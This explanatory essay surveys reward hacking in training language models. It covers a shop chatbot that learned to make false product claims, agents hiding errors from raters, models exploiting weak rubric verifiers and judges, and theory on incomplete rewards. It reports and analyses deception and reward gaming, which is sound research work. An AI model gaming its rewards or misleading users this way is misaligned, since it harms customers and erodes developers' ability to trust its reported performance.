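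In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying the rating. In their simulated shop, a chatbot knows the features of three products and a customer has to ask about them. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met their needs. A larger language model played the customer during training. Then 200 people tried the finished chatbots, rating them once before and once after learning the outcome. Buying a product that failed to meet the customer's requirement counted as −1, and buying nothing counted as 0. Buying a suitable product counted as up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

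| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The first had learned to make false claims, and on average its customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, it told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did.

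The outcomes in training were simulated, so nobody had to make a bad purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it is independent of what the chatbot tells the customer. The chatbot then gets no extra reward for making the customer too optimistic. An inaccurate simulation could still teach it to recommend the wrong products.

Delayed ratings can also miss some outcomes. In the study, only people who bought something learned whether it suited them, so a chatbot that talked a customer out of a good purchase would not get a worse rating later. Lenders similarly don't find out whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. The second chatbot was clearly better for customers despite this gap, but a company using real purchases would need another way to detect overly cautious advice.

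### Showing raters more, waiting, or asking about less

In the installation example, developers could show raters the full log, errors included. If they do so for only some cases, chosen at random, and the reward model averages the results, a hidden failure gets

$$0.4 - 2.4a,$$

where $a$ is the share of cases with a full log. Hiding the error still pays until $a$ reaches about 58%. A smaller share can be enough if the reward model itself receives the full log for every case and the developers train it only on the cases where raters saw one too. It can then learn that a hidden failure is worth −2 and apply this to the rest. This works only if raters can understand what they see. Those in the experiments of Wen and colleagues had the whole passage or program in front of them.

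The same calculation applies to waiting, with $a$ as the share of hidden failures that users discover before they rate the result. If users discover 70% within a week, a hidden failure gets an average reward of −1.28, so showing the error is better. If they discover only 40%, the average is −0.56 and hiding the error is still better. Waiting therefore works better for mistakes that users soon notice, such as a program that won't start, than for a security flaw that nobody finds for years. It can also suit long tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as coding agents work for hours at a time, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

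The narrowest option is to ask raters only about what they can fully see, such as whether an explanation is clear, and to measure separately whether the installation worked. Their answers will then be more reliable but will leave out most of what the user wants. Love reactions to Meta's chatbot mainly captured a positive tone, and giving them more weight made the chatbot less helpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted reactions only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would prevent a cheerful tone from making up for a useless answer.

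Developers who take this approach must also decide what to do with results that raters can't fully see. Discarding them would repeat Cursor's mistake, because an agent could avoid a bad rating by hiding its work. Developers could instead give every silent log the same score as a visible failure. In the example, the agent would then print everything, which has a true value of −0.15. That is slightly worse than showing only errors, but much better than the −0.50 from hiding them.

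## Rewards that a program can check and what they leave out

In the installation example, developers can use a verifiable reward by having a program start the software and check whether it works, so they don't have to rely on a rater to guess from a log that doesn't show whether the installation succeeded.

Developers like verifiable rewards for much the same reasons they like fully observed targets. A program scores every attempt, including those unlike anything a rater has seen, so a model can't raise its score by hiding its work from raters. A confident tone doesn't affect the score either, and running millions of checks costs little.

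In a common form of this training, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program marks each one 1 or 0. Each answer's mark is then compared with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an $A_i$ of 1.62 and each wrong one has −0.54. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

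Every check covers only part of what a user wants. A test suite runs code only on the inputs its writers thought of, and usually doesn't check whether the code is readable or secure. An answer key checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward with faulty reasoning or by guessing, which works one time in four on a question with four options. The key may also reject a right answer in an unexpected form. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats rule-based checks, reward models and AI judges as proxies for the true reward.

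### Predicting a target and optimizing it

A proxy that predicts the outcome well in existing records can fail once a system is trained to optimize it. Training with a reward changes the cases being scored, because the system produces new answers and repeats whatever scored well, regardless of why it did. This differs from predicting heart disease from an ECG, where the model doesn't change the ECG.

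Suppose three programmers have 4, 10 and 16 units of effort, and each divides it equally between quality that the tests check, $c$, and quality that the tests don't check, $u$, such as readability. If the value of each programmer's work is $\sqrt{c \times u}$, the values are 2, 5 and 8. Checked quality equals value in all three cases, so the correlation between them, the measure used earlier to compare targets, is 1.

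Now reward the programmer with ten units of effort for checked quality alone.

| Checked quality $c$ | Unchecked quality $u$ | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Moving from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1 raises the reward from 5 to 9 and cuts the value from 5 to 3. Following the reward would have helped a programmer who started at 2 and 8, but only as far as the second row. The reward keeps rising after that, so a developer who watches only the reward will not notice that the value has started to fall. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

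Optimization also reinforces outputs that a checker passes by mistake. A test suite that wrongly passes 1% of faulty programs would be good enough for grading most people's work. But if a model makes 500 attempts at a problem it can't solve, about five faulty programs will pass, and training will make programs like them more likely.

Even a small error in a reward can lead to the worst possible behavior, as *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) shows with an example. An agent waits 100 steps on average, takes an intermediate step with a reward of −1, then receives a reward of 20 and starts again. Its average reward is $19/102 \approx 0.19$ per step. Because the intermediate step leads to the goal, a designer gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1. Completing the cycle now earns an average of 0.21 per step, but staying at the intermediate step earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward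 will stay there forever, and its true reward will be −1 per step.

Van Roy cites an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, who used human preferences to train a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Players have to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The program climbed the ladder and got stuck at the top, probably because people had preferred clips that showed progress toward the key.

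### How much harm an omission can do

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimizing a reward that omits something people value must eventually do harm. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and the reward depends on only some of them. The value to people, $U(s)$, and the use of resources, $C(s)$, both rise with every attribute. Resource use has a limit, and each attribute has a minimum. The agent keeps changing the world until the reward approaches its maximum.

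If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor, because the agent could lower any omitted attribute still above its floor and use the freed resources to raise something the reward includes. In the programmer example, the process ends at 10 and 0.

Under their main theorem, optimization eventually brings value down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete reward that rises with the attributes it counts if and only if, for any given level of value, the states that are feasible with the available resources and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute is then worth less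 for the resources it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pattern with a system that recommends posts. Value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 3, 6 and 6, for a value of 16. Revenue and engagement quality can both rise to 3.5 without lowering the other two, which brings the value to 19. But a system that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement quality will keep raising them until both are 7.07 and the other two are zero, which lowers the value to 14.1.

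Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors on the attributes are low enough, and they may not be. In Neth's example, value is $x + y$, neither attribute can be negative, resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the reward counts only $x$. Maximizing the reward gives $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a value of about 4.25. That is a loss if both attributes start at 3, where value is 6, but a slight gain if both start at 2, where value is 4. The compactness condition also excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although optimization can plainly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

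Neth proposes a different condition. At least one omitted attribute must start above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the starting point. The programmer example meets this condition when both attributes start at 5, because work with no unchecked quality has zero value. The loss is limited, since value can't fall below zero. Neth's argument applies to the end of the process and does not establish how soon the harm begins.

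Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't locate the turning point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The argument doesn't establish where a developer should set that limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to have the agent hold the omitted attributes constant, if it can, so that a suitable reward rises only when value does. The other is to keep revising the reward so that it covers whatever currently adds the most value for the resources used. For example, when checked quality is 9 and unchecked quality is 1, a little more unchecked quality is worth nine times as much as the same amount of checked quality, so people should switch the reward to $u$. This second remedy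 works if the agent doesn't waste resources and people revise the reward often enough.

Neth notes that switching the reward to $u$ requires a way to measure $u$, and that $u$ was left out because there was no way to measure it. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Developers could learn this by having experts judge a small random sample of answers at intervals during training.

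### The case for weaker incentives

Employers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Economists had trouble explaining why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer has a good measure of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained this by considering jobs with several tasks. A bonus for one task makes people work harder at it, but also draws time and attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be, and sometimes there should be no bonus at all.

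Suppose a programmer on a fixed wage divides ten units of effort equally between checked and unchecked quality, which produces a value of 5. With a bonus for passing tests, the programmer puts in 14 units, but 13 of them go to checked quality. The value falls to $\sqrt{13 \times 1} \approx 3.6$, even though the programmer is working harder.

The argument assumes that people are willing to do a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus, and that the tasks compete for their effort. If readable code were much easier to get through the tests, a bonus for passing them would improve both readability and test results.

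The habits a language model learned earlier play a similar role to the programmer's unpaid diligence. A model that already writes fairly readable code may lose the habit if developers train it hard on test results alone. Developers can do the equivalent of weakening a bonus by stopping training sooner or adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues note that such a penalty slows learning, and that some recent projects have dropped it when using rule-based rewards.

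One proposed method steers training away from places where a small change in the model causes a large change in the reward, because a very sharp peak in the reward is often a mistake in the proxy. In one experiment, a small model learned to solve arithmetic word problems from the verdicts of a larger model that had the correct answers. With ordinary training, the small model learned to exploit the judge and its true score collapsed, which did not happen with the new method.

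*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on economics to argue that gaps in a reward are as unavoidable as gaps in an employment contract, even with good engineering. Employees fill many of the gaps in their contracts by considering what their community regards as wrong, and AI systems would need a technical way to do the same.

### Rubrics that reward completeness

Many questions have no answer key. For these, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a particular question, and have a language model, the verifier, check an answer against each one. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

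$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A medical rubric might require an answer to list at least three symptoms, or to recommend seeing a doctor.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on such rubrics, using about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and 19,800 science questions in others. In each field they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a separate panel of judges.

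The researchers measured the share of the model's newly earned credits on criteria that all three judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement or for a claim that the answer never stated.

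With the weak verifier, the reward was still rising at the end of training, although the panel's scores had peaked midway. The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

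A better verifier can't correct for what a rubric omits. After medical training with the stronger verifier, three judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

| Rating without the rubric | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
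| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The stronger verifier reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the stronger one (1.02 when averaged across all three judges, as in the table). In science, the decline shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31.

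The likely cause is the content of the rubrics. In the medical rubrics, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the model met more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. It is easy to list facts an answer should include, but nobody can list every way it could be wrong or padded.

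The gap is probably due in part to the judges' instructions, which were to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. The judges were therefore looking for faults that the rubric mostly left out. Training also taught the model something useful. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians, the model trained with the stronger verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.316. Judges without the rubric still rated its answers there below the original model's, but only by 0.24 points. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, which fits the explanation, although the researchers did not test it by changing the weights. They also trained only one model in each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

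A test of behavior can lose its value in the same way. If developers train a model on cases that resemble the test, its score can rise even if its behavior elsewhere doesn't improve, so at least one evaluation should stay out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench as that separate evaluation. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising.

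### Proofs checked by Lean

Mathematical proof is the best case for a verifiable reward. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a theorem as a formal statement, and a small program checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms and earlier results, however long the proof is. An argument that merely looks convincing fails. Developers have to reject proofs that introduce new axioms or use Lean's placeholder for a missing step, but a program can detect both.

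Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind. By Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if the formal statement doesn't exclude it, $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ is a counterexample. Lean will then accept a one-line disproof of the formal statement, even though the theorem is true.

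Such slips matter more when a system searches for anything it can prove. Suppose developers translate 1,000 open problems into Lean, and 50 of the translations (5%) contain an easy loophole. If the system solves all 50 of those and 10% of the other 950, Lean will accept 145 proofs, and 50 of them (34%) will prove the wrong statement.

This gap is much easier to close than the one in a medical rubric. A mathematician only has to review the problems the system has solved, and for each one only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. These may take up a page when the proof runs to thousands of lines. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether its proof helps anyone understand it. That matters to someone who hopes to learn a new method from the proof, but hardly at all to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

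### Correctness first, judged quality second

Developers can also combine a program's verdict with a judgment of quality. The simplest way is to add the two scores, but a polished wrong answer may then beat a clumsy right one. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, instead rank a group of answers by correctness and use the judged score only to order answers with the same verdict. The judge is a reward model that scores the steps of the reasoning. In a group of $G$ answers, the one ranked $\rho$ gets

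$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho - 1)}{G - 1},$$

which takes the place of the earlier formula. Suppose three of six answers are correct, but the judge gives its highest score to a wrong one. That answer ranks fourth and gets −0.4, so training makes it less likely. If the judge's score alone decided the order, it would get +2.

The researchers compared several ways of training the same math model, and averaged its accuracy over seven sets of problems.

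| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% |
| Ranking by judged score only | 37.1% |
| Sum with equal weights | 37.5% |
| Sum with 80% of the weight on correctness | 39.5% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

G3PO also beat correctness alone on multiple-choice medical questions, 65.2% to 62.7%. Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's advantage to giving correctness strict priority. But if judged scores run from 0 to 1, an 80% weight on correctness already ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one and orders the answers within each group by judged score, just as G3PO does. The last 2.6 points must therefore come from something else, perhaps the even spacing between ranks, or chance, since each math result comes from a single training run.

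Putting correctness first limited the harm from long training. When the researchers trained three times as long, the judged score under G3PO rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers nearly doubled in length, but accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.6%. With the sum of the two rewards, the judged score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

Treating correctness as pass or fail, as G3PO does, helps. In the programmer example, suppose the tests require a checked quality of 5, and a reviewer ranks the programs that pass by their unchecked quality. The best division of effort is then 5 on checked quality and 5 on unchecked quality, which also gives the highest value. With a pass mark of 9, the best division would be 9 and 1. If the developer ranked programs by their exact checked quality and used the reviewer only to break ties, it would be 10 and 0. A correctness-first design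 therefore works best when programmers can meet the pass mark and still have enough effort left for unchecked quality.

The design also prevents the judge from correcting the checker's mistakes. Suppose an answer key rejects a correct answer because of its form and accepts a wrong one, and the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.1. G3PO ranks the wrong answer higher. A weighted sum with 40% on the checker and 60% on the judge would rank the correct answer higher, with $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ against $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. But if the checker were right and the judge gave 0.9 to a polished wrong answer and 0.1 to a clumsy correct one, the same weights would rank the wrong answer higher. Developers can decide how far to trust the checker by having experts examine a random sample of the cases in which it and the judge disagree.

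When all the answers to a problem pass or all of them fail, G3PO ranks them by judged score alone. If a problem is too hard for the model and every answer fails, training then favors the wrong answers that the judge scores highest. Developers could skip the groups in which every answer fails and keep those in which every answer passes, because there the judge ranks only answers that the checker has accepted.
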